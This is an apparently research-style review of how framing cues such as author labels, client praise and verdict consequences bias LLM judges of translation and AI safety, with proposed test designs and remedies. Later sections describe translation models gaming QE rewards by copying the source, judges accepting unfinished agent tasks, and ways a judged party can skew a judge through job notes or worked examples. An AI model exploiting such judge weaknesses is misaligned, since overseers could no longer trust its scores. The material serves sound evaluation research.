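If software calculates the score from the error list, a cue can change the score only by changing the list. This protection is certain because it follows from the arithmetic. A cue may plausibly bias an error list less than it biases a bare score, but none of these experiments gave the same cue to evaluators that list errors and evaluators that only give a score.

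Some indirect evidence supports the idea that listing errors protects the score. Old scores had their weakest effect on code review in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, and model names changed detailed ratings of blog posts less than they changed the choice of a winner. In Mehrabi and colleagues' study, instructions in the language of the text lowered fluency scores most, while scores for adequacy, which is easier to check, changed by at most half a point.

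Other results suggest that being able to check a translation against its source does little to protect the score. Gao and colleagues had LLMs compare two Chinese translations of the same English text, then repeat the comparison with the order swapped. On average, the verdict stayed the same in 65.6% of cases for faithfulness, 67.4% for fluency and 65.6% for style. Faithfulness was no more stable than style, even though the judges had the source. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 were generally more consistent.

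*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of structured scoring, cites work by Pombal and colleagues in which judges favoured their own model family even under fully objective criteria. The judges accepted wrong answers as satisfactory up to 50% of the time.

Dividing a judgment into separate items doesn't make the items independent. According to *Curse of Knowledge* (2025), judges that receive several criteria tend to give them similar scores, which psychologists call a halo effect. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one item can change when the other items in the prompt change, even if the text stays the same. So if a famous name makes a translation seem more elegant, the evaluator might also judge its accuracy more leniently.

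One advantage of listing errors is that a person can correct the list. The translators in Riley and colleagues' study deleted most of the planted false errors, but nobody could correct a bare score of 85 that way.

Correcting a list of errors works better against unfair penalties than against unfair leniency. A reviewer can remove an invented error by checking only the marked words, but has to read the whole translation against its source to find an error the evaluator overlooked because of a flattering cue. In Riley and colleagues' data, translators working from scratch marked 2.7 times as many errors as the software, so a reviewer who checked only the software's marks would have missed most of what the translators found.

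## Testing a translation evaluator directly

A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no published test in which a translation evaluator scored the same translation with and without a note about its author, the client's satisfaction or an expected rating. Experiments with such notes tested tasks other than translation scoring, and those on translation evaluators changed other parts of the prompt. Companies that sell translation software may have run unpublished tests.

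Leiter and Eger came closest to a direct test in 2024, when they worded the scoring task in 24 ways. In one wording, the user fears his boss might fire him, and in another the job is "not important at all". They reported only correlations with human scores, but if they kept the raw scores, they could check whether the wording raised or lowered them. In the first phase alone, seven models scored 1,000 translations and 320 summaries under 720 prompts. Reanalysing those scores would take little work. It would only be a start, because the models are old and the wordings mostly convey the user's mood rather than anyone's opinion of the translation.

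Other researchers name the kind of author in every prompt, so they can't compare scores with and without the label. The error-detection prompts in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) all begin with a statement that an LLM produced the translation. Kocmi and Federmann's GEMBA-MQM prompt contains the words "machine translation" five times: once in the opening instructions, once in each of the three worked examples, and once with the translation to be scored. Deleting "machine" in those five places and scoring the same translations again would be a simple way to test the effect of an authorship label.

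### The translations and the notes

A fuller test could start from the WMT data that Almaghout and colleagues used, in which the 2023 English–German and Chinese–English translations have three independent rounds of MQM annotation. The cue effect is the difference between two machine scores, so it can be measured without human annotations. The annotations are needed to find out whether a shift moves the score towards the experts' scores or away from them, and whether the extra errors the evaluator reports with an unfavourable note are on words that an expert also marked.

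The experts have to work blind too, or the standard they set may have the same bias as the evaluator. In *TransEvalnia* (2025), for example, raters didn't know whether a person or one of four LLMs had produced each English–Japanese translation.

Kocmi and Federmann warn that GPT-4 may have seen any published test set during training. If a model has memorized the annotations, a note that would change its scores on a new text might not change them on a published one, so some of the translations should be unpublished.

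The evaluator scores every translation blind, with a neutral sentence, and with a favourable and an unfavourable version of each cue.

| Cue | Favourable note | Unfavourable note | What counts as a true note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | "A certified translator produced this." | "A free online tool produced this." | it names the real kind of author |
| Client | "The client was delighted with this." | "The client was unhappy with this." | it fits the experts' annotations |
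| Expected rating | "This vendor usually scores 95." | "This vendor usually scores 60." | it is close to the system's real average |

The neutral sentence should be about as long as the notes and not mention quality, such as "The agency stores this file in a shared folder." Domhan and Zhu found that input length alone changes how many errors a model lists. One sentence is a small addition, but without this condition testers couldn't tell whether an effect came from the note's content or from adding any note.

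True labels alone would give a misleading result. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional annotators rated human translations clearly above machine ones. An evaluator that scores correctly labelled human translations higher may therefore just be right. The remedy is to put both labels on both kinds of translation, as Chae and colleagues did with their story elements. Their statistical model carries over with small changes:

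$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_L \cdot \text{label} + \beta_A \cdot \text{author} + \beta_{LA} \cdot (\text{label} \times \text{author}) + \text{segment} + \text{error}$$

Here $\beta_L$ is the effect of the label, $\beta_A$ is the difference between the evaluator's scores for human and machine translations, and $\beta_{LA}$ measures how much the label's effect differs between the two. For instance, an evaluator might ignore the label "certified translator" on an obviously clumsy machine translation. The "segment" term accounts for some segments being harder to translate than others.

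WMT's translations have no clients, so a note about a client's opinion can't be true. The closest substitute is a note that fits the experts' annotations, such as one saying the client was delighted with a translation in which the experts marked no errors. For expected ratings, a researcher can calculate each system's real average. Testing the evaluator with both true and false expected ratings would show whether the true ones make its scores more accurate.

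Each note also needs more than one wording. Haverals and Martin repeated their test on language models with the labels "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", and the models still favored the text with the human label by a similar margin. If only one of three wordings had an effect, the cause would probably be something specific to that wording.

The last condition is a genuine requirement, which should change the score. Without it, if no cue changed the score, the evaluator could be independent or could simply be ignoring that part of the prompt. An experimenter can write a suitable rule for almost any segment by prescribing a different word from the one in the translation, such as *Auftrag* where the translation has *Vertrag*. The score should fall by the penalty for one error. A second rule that the translation already follows should not change the score.

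The evaluator should see one translation at a time, because the order of a pair can affect its judgement. When Gao and colleagues swapped the two translations in each pair, agreement with human annotators fell from 60.9% to 44.6% for MT-Ranker-Large, a specialised ranking model, and from 61.6% to 41.9% for a larger version. An effect of that size could easily hide the influence of a label. An experimenter who needs pairs can run each one in both orders.

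### Running it

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a study of how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, Kaplan (2026) found that the same unmodified model gave results up to about 3 percentage points apart on different servers. Scoring all the blind prompts on Monday and all the labelled ones on Friday could therefore produce a difference unrelated to the labels if the server changed in between. Mixing the conditions in random order on one server avoids this.

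Kaplan also had each model answer every question twice and compared the two sets of answers, whose true difference is zero. On the main set of questions, the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, which is what chance would produce. Comparing two blind runs of the translation evaluator provides the same check. If their scores differ by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the test itself.

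The test should also use the evaluator's normal reasoning setting, and ideally be run with reasoning both on and off. One of Kaplan's models, fine-tuned on mostly harmful medical advice, gave almost the same answers as a harmlessly tuned version when it could reason first. With reasoning off, it chose the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. It is unknown whether reasoning hides or prevents cue effects in translation.

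Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to 0 to make scores vary less, unless that is the setting of interest. At temperature 0, the evaluator gives an error on the border between minor and major the same label almost every time. A note that would change how often each label occurs at the normal temperature then either flips the label or appears to do nothing.

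Some calls will fail. Almaghout and colleagues dropped every segment for which any model returned an unreadable answer, a total of 1.1% of the 2023 data. Losses can be much larger with small models. In the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, 27.4% of Llama-3.2-3B's sets of three answers, one per condition, were incomplete. If a note makes failures more common on bad translations, dropping the failed calls raises the average score for that condition, so the results should include the number of failures in each condition.

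### Measuring the effect and where it arises

For segment $i$, let $\bar S_i$ be the average score over repeated runs in one condition. The paired cue effect is

$$d_i = \bar S_i(\text{cue}) - \bar S_i(\text{neutral}), \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

Using the blind score instead of the neutral one gives the cue effect as defined at the start. Subtracting segment by segment removes the differences in quality between translations, which are usually far larger than any effect of a note. By Miller's formula, pairing halves the variance of the difference when the two sets of scores vary equally and correlate at 0.5. Here the same model scores the same text twice, so the correlation should be higher and the reduction in variance larger.

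For any two runs, the change in score is exactly the sum of three parts, for the errors listed, their severity and the final number:

$$\Delta S = (P_{\text{lost}} - P_{\text{new}}) + \sum_{\text{shared}} (w_{\text{neutral}} - w_{\text{cue}}) + (g_{\text{cue}} - g_{\text{neutral}})$$

$P_{\text{lost}}$ is the points for errors that appear only without the cue, and $P_{\text{new}}$ the points for errors that appear only with it. $w$ is the points for an error on both lists, and $g$ is the stated score minus the score that follows from the list. (The floor of −25 would break the equation, so it is best to leave the floor out of this step.)

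Here are invented results for the earlier sentence about the meeting. With the neutral sentence in the prompt, the evaluator lists all three errors and gives a total of −7. When told that a certified translator did the work, it misses the "begin" error, marks the wrong weekday as minor, and gives a total of −1, although the errors it lists add up to −2.

| Part of the change | What happened | Points |
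|---|---|---|
| Errors noticed | "begin" is missing from the list | +1 |
| Severity | the wrong weekday costs 1 instead of 5 | +4 |
| Final number | the stated score is 1 above the list | +1 |
| Total cue effect | from −7 to −1 | +6 |

To do this automatically, software has to recognise when two lists contain the same error. It can locate each error by searching the text for the words the model quoted, as Almaghout and colleagues did. They found that the positions given by the models were unusable, because at least 80% of the stretches of text at those positions didn't match the quoted words.

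Even with identical prompts, a second run will lose some of the errors reported in the first and add new ones. Counting only the lost errors would make any favourable note seem to bias the evaluator, so the formula subtracts the new errors from the lost ones. The two blind runs show how much change to expect without a cue.

### How many segments it takes

Suppose an experimenter scores 20 segments 100 times with a note and 100 times without it. The 2,000 paired differences measure the note's effect on those 20 segments very precisely, but they can't support a claim about translations in general. If the note happens to affect those segments more than most texts, another thousand runs won't correct the overestimate.

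Miller's formula for the standard error separates the two sources of uncertainty:

$$\text{SE}(\bar d) = \sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K}{n}}$$

$\omega^2$ is the variance of the true cue effect across segments, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances between runs in the two conditions, $K$ is the number of runs per condition, and $n$ is the number of segments. More runs shrink only the last two terms in the numerator.

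In an invented example, $\omega^2$ is 4 and each run has a variance of 6. A single pair of runs then has a variance of 16, or a standard deviation of 4 MQM points. With 20 segments and 100 runs each, the standard error is 0.45. Treating the 2,000 differences as independent gives 0.09, which is five times too small. The experimenter would claim that the test can detect shifts of 0.25 points, when it can reliably detect only shifts of about 1.3 points or more. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, includes a correction for this mistake. Kapetanovic and colleagues avoided it by treating texts, not individual scores, as the units.

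A shift of 0.5 points is a sensible target. It is half a minor error, about what the human label would be worth if the preference in Popov's file-name study carried over to translation. For a standard deviation of 4, a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the shift, the number of segments is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 4^2}{0.5^2} \approx 500$$

With the invented variances above, five runs per condition would reduce the number of segments needed to about 200, but would double the number of calls in each condition from about 500 to 1,000. Even unlimited runs couldn't reduce the number of segments below about 125. Adding new segments therefore uses calls more efficiently than repeating runs, as long as enough segments are available.

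The 500 segments must also be independent. Sentences from the same document share a topic, a style and often a translator, so a note may affect them similarly. If each document supplies $m$ segments whose cue effects correlate at $\rho$, the required number of segments grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With ten segments per document and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, which raises the requirement to about 950 segments. The adjustment can be large. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

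Several translations of the same source sentence also form a cluster. The 2022 WMT set that Kocmi and Federmann used has about 106,000 scored segments, but only about 2,000 source sentences for each of three language pairs. The easiest solution is to use one translation per source sentence.

Testing six notes makes it more likely that one of them will seem to matter by chance. The strictest standard correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by six, raises the number of segments needed from 500 to about 775.

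The standard deviation of 4 is a guess, and an estimate from a pilot with perhaps 50 segments should replace it. Junczys-Dowmunt's ten scores for one headline had a standard deviation of 19 points, or 7.6 with WMT's floor. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 8, the test would need four times as many segments, about 2,000. Results from the pilot shouldn't count towards the final estimate if they helped decide which notes to test. Kaplan picked one type of behaviour because it had shifted by about 18 percentage points in a trial run, but it shifted by only 12 on new questions.

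Two blind runs, the neutral sentence, six notes and one requirement make ten conditions, so 1,000 segments take 10,000 calls. At the prices the Yandex researchers reported, that costs a few hundred dollars at most, so price can't be the reason nobody has published such a test.

### What a small shift does at a pass mark

An agency that rejects translations below a fixed score may immediately notice even an average shift of a third of a point. The next table uses invented numbers. Of 1,000 translations, 600 pass with a score of −4 or better, and 150 of those score exactly −4.

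| Effect of an unfavourable note | Change in average score | Translations that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 600 |
| One extra minor error in 300 flawless translations | −0.3 | 600 |
| One minor error becomes major in 75 passing translations | −0.3 | 525 |
| One extra minor error in 300 translations, including all 150 at −4 | −0.3 | 450 |

The average falls by the same amount in the last three rows, but the pass rate falls by 0, 7.5 or 15 percentage points. Because the average alone doesn't distinguish these cases, a test should also report the change in the pass rate at the agency's actual pass mark.

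Translations near the pass mark will pass in one run and fail in the next even when no note is added. The net effect of a note is therefore the number of translations that change from pass to fail minus the number that change from fail to pass. If 10% of verdicts change between conditions, detecting a net shift of 3 percentage points takes about 865 segments, more than the 500 needed for the average score.

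Some users check a fixed share of translations instead of setting a pass mark. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, used GEMBA scores to choose which translations from Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon, a scholar should check first. Checking the worst-scoring 10% caught 81.6% of the major errors, as judged by a panel of LLMs. A note that lowered every score equally would not change which translations were checked. But a flattering note that raised only one translator's scores would move some of that translator's work out of the worst 10%, leaving its errors unchecked.

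### Showing that a note makes no difference

A test that finds no significant effect may have been too small to detect one. To support the claim that a note doesn't matter, the experimenter first decides how large an effect would matter, say 0.5 points in either direction. If the whole 90% confidence interval for the average effect lies within that margin, the data support the claim. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin, at 5% each.

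The examples in this table are invented and again assume a standard deviation of 4.

| Segments | Average effect | 90% interval | Conclusion for a margin of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00 | −0.93 to 0.93 | undecided |
| 500 | 0.10 | −0.19 to 0.39 | too small to matter |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 | undecided |
| 5,000 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.24 | real, but too small to matter |

In the first row, the measured effect is zero, but the test still can't rule out a shift of almost a full point. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level would find "no significant effect" in the third row, although an effect above the margin remains possible. If the true effect is zero, about 550 segments give an 80% chance of reaching the conclusion in the second row.

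The margin has to be fixed before anyone sees the results, since almost any finding looks negligible if the margin is wide enough. Kaplan notes that the study's own reference margins weren't fixed in advance. The right margin also depends on what the scores are for. Half a minor error is small for one segment, but a developer choosing between two systems 0.3 points apart would need a margin well below 0.3. Halving the margin requires four times as many segments.

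An average near zero can also hide opposite effects. In Popov's study, file names influenced Claude mostly in ways that differed from text to text. A note that adds 2 points to half of the translations and takes 2 from the other half would easily pass the equivalence test. With at least two runs per condition, the experimenter can estimate $\omega$, the spread of the true effects, and should report it beside the average.

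### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripping metadata | names, file names, old scores | clues in the text itself | a few lines of code |
| Separating the brief from opinions | praise, complaints, incentives | requirements, and any sorting mistakes | some minutes per job |
| Recomputing the score from the list | a stated number that doesn't fit the list | changes in errors and severity | practically nothing |
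| Auditing with swapped cues | nothing by itself | everything, but with a known size | two calls per audited segment |

Stripping metadata should come first, because a name that isn't in the prompt can't influence the score. Copying only the permitted fields into the prompt is safer than deleting the forbidden ones, because deletion misses any forbidden field added to the database later. Stripping doesn't help when the document itself contains the translator's name, or when a model scores a translation full of phrases that it often produces itself.

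Stripping everything would also remove the client's requirements, and then the evaluator couldn't penalise a translation for breaking them. Someone therefore has to separate the rules in the client's messages from the reactions. This usually needs doing only once per job, because one brief covers all the segments. An LLM could do it in a separate call, preferably without seeing the translation, since its opinion of the translation might affect which remarks it treats as rules. Merx and colleagues' judge, which scores meaning and fit separately, is a good model for the scoring step that follows.

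Recomputing the score takes little effort, so it is always worth doing when the evaluator lists errors. In the invented example above, it would have removed 1 of the 6 points.

Of the four, only an audit with swapped cues can show whether the others worked. An agency might take 100 recent segments from each of two vendors and score every segment twice, once under each vendor's name. If the translations score higher under one name regardless of who made them, the name is influencing the score. With 200 segments and a standard deviation of 4, the audit can reliably detect a difference of about 0.8 points between the names. It can't detect an influence that both names share, which would take a third run with no vendor names.

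The audit is worth repeating whenever the prompt or the model changes. Kaplan points out that providers update models without renaming them, so an agency may not know that it has a new evaluator. Running the audit on the same segments every month would also reveal these updates, because the blind scores would shift.

An agency could also permanently score every translation under both vendors' names and average the results, which cancels any preference for one vendor over the other. This doubles the cost of scoring, while deleting the name has the same effect for free, so it makes sense only where the cue can't be removed, for example when the vendor's name is part of the text. Telling the evaluator to ignore the name is cheaper than scoring twice, but such warnings had mixed results with old scores, so an agency that relies on one should include it in the audit.

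## What this means for automated oversight

In many pipelines, the next step for a translation depends only on its score, and no linguist rereads it before delivery. A note that shifts the score by half a point can then do harm that a linguist's review would mostly prevent.

### Scores as gates and rewards

Phrase, a company that sells translation software, offers a QE system that predicts an MQM score between 0 and 100. Customers choose a threshold, and translations that score below it go to a human editor or another round of machine correction. According to Phrase, those that reach it skip these steps. In one paper in the proceedings of the Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation (2026), a jury of LLMs decides whether a translation can be released without human editing, which the paper defines as the translation having no major or critical errors.

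When an automated score decides whether a person checks a translation before release, a note that lowers the score of a good translation, such as a client's negative opinion, only leads to an unnecessary edit. A note that raises the score of a bad translation is more harmful because the translation is then released without anyone reading it.

The gates are also fairly weak without any cues. Garland and Berger (2026), in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, estimated how often an evaluator scores a faulty segment worse than a flawless one. Guessing would achieve 50%. On English–German, GEMBA-MQM reached 83% for a poor translation system but only 69% for the best one. Checking the worst-scoring 10% of Pali translations caught 81.6% of major errors by an LLM panel's labels, but only 47.3% in a set that Metzger had labelled personally. Part of that gap may come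 from a higher share of errors in Metzger's set.

Developers also use automated scores to train translation models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several translations, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes open translation models trained this way. The rewards included MetricX, a separate model that lists MQM errors, and an LLM judge that marked unnatural phrases. The judge was the same base model that the researchers were training, so any self-preference it had would have affected the reward.

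MetricX scores improved for all 55 language pairs. Professional translators found the largest model better than its predecessor in seven of the ten pairs they checked. From English into German, MetricX's error score fell from 1.63 to 1.19, but the translators' error score barely changed, going from 2.2 before training to 2.3 after. From Japanese into English, the translators' error score rose from 11.6 to 13.4 because the model mistranslated more names. The two kinds of score come from different test sets, but a better reward score didn't guarantee a better translation.

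*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports worse failures. For some languages, models trained on QE scores learned to repeat the source sentence instead of translating it. In one example, xCOMET gave 97.90 out of 100 to a Korean translation when the task was to translate into Chinese. The researchers added a language check that gives any translation in the wrong language the lowest possible reward. They also added a score for how completely the words of the source and translation match up.

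A model in training would probably learn to exploit a framing cue in the same way, though these failures didn't involve one. If a judge gave higher scores to translations that ended with "Checked by a certified translator", a model could learn to add that line. This could happen wherever an LLM's verdict is the reward. In one experiment in *HOMURA* (2026), for example, DeepSeek-V3's yes-or-no verdict on each translation was the entire quality reward.

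Outside translation, LLM judges already moderate content, select preferred answers for training, and settle disagreements between AI agents, according to Kapetanovic and colleagues. Developers also use them to check whether an AI agent has finished a task on a computer. In *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for such judges, the most common mistake of every judge tested was accepting an unfinished task, which accounted for two thirds of all errors.

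### The judged party often supplies the context

An agency that scores its own deliveries usually also writes the notes attached to them. Similarly, an AI agent may write the summary of its work that a judge reads. Neither has to mean to deceive, since "final version, approved by our senior reviewer" is an ordinary job note.

Worked examples in the prompt can also influence the result. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested judges that assessed answers to questions about videos. When most of the example verdicts were acceptances, the judge accepted about 82% of answers, 20 to 30 percentage points more than human consensus. When the examples were equally skewed towards rejection, the judge was in line with the humans. Someone could therefore get a high pass rate by choosing mostly acceptances as examples, even if every example verdict was correct.

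The choice of judge can have a similar effect. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of model, prompt and scale and found them 96.5% accurate on average. But on answers that nearly matched the correct one, GPT-5.5 was never lenient and Gemini 3.7 Flash always was. A vendor who can choose between them could largely determine the results in borderline cases while truthfully describing either judge as accurate.

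### What a second judge adds

Suppose two judges each miss 20% of faulty translations. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. More generally, if each misses a share $p$ of the faults and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two judges each miss 20% of faulty translations and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both miss the same one is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, or 12%. Out of 1,000 faulty translations, the first judge misses 200. The second would catch 160 of those if its misses were independent, but catches only 80 with this correlation.

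Showing the second judge the first one's verdict can easily produce such a correlation. If the second judge copies the verdict half the time and otherwise decides independently, both miss 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12% of the faults. In this simple model, the correlation equals the share of verdicts copied. Real judges may copy a lot. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' compliance data, a wrong earlier label prevented almost half of GPT-4.1's corrections.

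Judges also share errors when they never see each other's verdicts. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The table applies the formula to their average error rates and correlations. (An error here means choosing the worse response, not missing a fault.)

| Judges | Error rate | Correlation | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong with this correlation |
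|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 20% | 0.50 | 4% | 12% |
| General test (RewardBench) | 8% | 0.56 | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| Safety test (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 29% | 0.60 | 8.4% | 20.8% |

On the general test, Hossain and colleagues found that the models erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, close to the ratio in the table. On the safety test, two of these judges would agree on the wrong answer for about one pair in five.

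Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem, since errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different providers as they were among Google's own models. Errors of frontier models and smaller open models had a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, so by the same kind of calculation, a frontier model and a small model would still both be wrong on about 5% of the general test.

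Adding models to a panel reduces errors slowly because the models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes carried as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. Some of those items may be ambiguous, because the reference answers came from a majority vote among 100 people.

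Researchers who check LLM judges can introduce the same dependence. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), one author rated 65 transcripts for signs that an AI system had realised it was being tested. The author read the LLM judges' verdicts and reasons while rating, so agreement between the human and the judges may partly reflect anchoring. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) blinded its first judge well by showing it only the response, not the instructions behind it, but sent disputed cases to a panel that saw the earlier labels. The risk there is smaller because the earlier labels disagreed, so they didn't all bias the panel in the same direction.

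### Judges told what depends on the verdict

A client's note that a contract depends on the score has a close counterpart in AI safety. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told judges what their verdicts would mean for the model they were assessing. The judges were three open models, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1. They labelled each response in a fixed set of 1,520 as safe or unsafe. Some responses were harmless, some subtly harmful, some openly harmful and some refusals.

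Each judge saw every response under four system prompts, giving 18,240 verdicts in total. The baseline prompt mentioned no consequences. The other three each added one: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be permanently withdrawn, or high-scoring models would be released to millions of users. The table shows how often the judges labelled the subtly harmful responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, as unsafe.

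| Judge | No consequence | Retraining | Withdrawal | Wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

Every notice made every judge more lenient on these responses. The notice about wide release caused the largest fall, 9.8 percentage points, even though leniency in that case would expose millions of people to a harmful model.

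The effect was smaller and less consistent elsewhere. Across HarmBench and a second safety benchmark, WildGuard, Gupta and colleagues report that the share of unsafe verdicts fell by an average of 3.0 points for retraining, 2.6 for withdrawal and 3.0 for release. Simple averages of their detailed results are only about 2.2, 1.3 and 1.2 points. In those results, the share fell in 46 of 72 comparisons, rose in 16 and didn't change in 10.

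The judges may also have reacted to something other than the consequences described in the notices. All three notices began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", and the experiment had no neutral notice of similar length for comparison. Since threats and rewards had similar effects, any official-sounding notice might have had the same effect. Some of the leniency was also an improvement, because Qwen wrongly flagged 7.3% of the harmless HarmBench responses with each notice, down from 10.0% at baseline.

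Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for references to the consequences and found none in 4,560 verdicts. That fits the earlier finding that judges rarely mention authorship labels in their reasons. But the search terms included "consequence" and "production", which should occasionally appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. A count of zero may mean the search didn't work properly.

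Even so, leaving the consequences out of the prompt has no drawback. The models in this experiment are well behind the current frontier, so newer judges still need to be tested to see whether they react the same way.

### Where translation is a poor guide

A translation evaluator can compare a translation with its source and see that "Tuesday" doesn't match "Donnerstag" (Thursday). Many safety judges have no such reference when deciding, for example, whether an explanation of household chemicals is too detailed. The judges in Gupta and colleagues' experiment flagged only about a third of the subtly harmful responses, even without a notice. If cues mostly affect borderline decisions, translation results may understate the risk in safety work.

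Some safety judgments do have a reference point, and withholding it from the judge causes serious errors. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that said its sources didn't contain the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this answer found no fault in three attempts. When the prompt included the sources, the judge pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

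In a larger test, three judges decided whether documents supported a set of claims. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them, where 0.5 is chance. The most expensive judge did far worse without the documents than the cheapest one did with them.

Feedback from a judge that lacks such information can be worse than no feedback. When a model revised its answers after comments from a judge that couldn't see the instructions, the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. Simply asking the model to revise raised the share to 87%. Hiding too much from a judge can therefore do more damage than most of the biasing cues in this field.

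Helpful context is also harder to separate from framing in safety work than in translation scoring. A wrong date is wrong no matter who translated it, but a question about toxic fumes may deserve a fuller answer if a laboratory's safety officer asks it. The person claiming to be the safety officer also wants the answer, so they may have a reason to lie about their role.

In a milder case, *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave safety judges short explanations of regional or very recent terms. An explanation doesn't change the text or the safety policy, so it would count as a framing cue under the definition used for translation, but it can correct a judge's misunderstanding. Counting changed verdicts is therefore not enough, and the researchers also measured whether the changes made the verdicts more accurate.

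### What to show, what to hide and who decides

| Information | Give it to the judge? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source text, or the task and a log of the agent's actions | yes | many errors are invisible without it |
| Translation brief, or the safety policy | yes, as neutral rules | it defines what counts as an error |
| Explanations of terms, facts about the user | yes, once someone independent has checked them | they can change the correct verdict |
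| Author, model name, reputation | no, unless the policy makes identity relevant | the judge should assess the work |
| Earlier scores and other judges' verdicts | only after it has recorded its own | they make errors more correlated |
| Consequences of the verdict | no | they aren't evidence about the work |

Even material that looks relevant needs testing before it is given to the judge. Kumar and colleagues found that adding a correct reference summary beside a news article removed 82% of the precision the judge had gained from the article. By contrast, stating the requirements cut false alarms more than anything else they added. The judge should also start each case in a new conversation, because *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found that earlier gradings in the same session biased later ones.

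Whoever is harmed by a wrong acceptance, or someone acting for them, should control the prompt. For an agency's deliveries, this is the client. For a new AI model, it could be an outside evaluator or a team that doesn't depend on the release. The same party must also control the choice of judge, the worked examples and the threshold, since each can change the pass rate without any mention of the author. The party being judged can still submit facts it considers relevant in a separate field, which the controller checks before passing anything on.

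Software can enforce part of this separation. Bhardwaj and colleagues' Sanskrit system checks at startup that its internal and outside judges come from different model families. The outside judge runs on a separate machine and sees each finished translation once. A failed call counts as a missing score rather than a zero, so a technical fault isn't mistaken for a bad translation. Checking model families can't detect errors the judges share or a flattering job note, so the controller still needs regular audits with swapped cues and some cases with trusted human labels.
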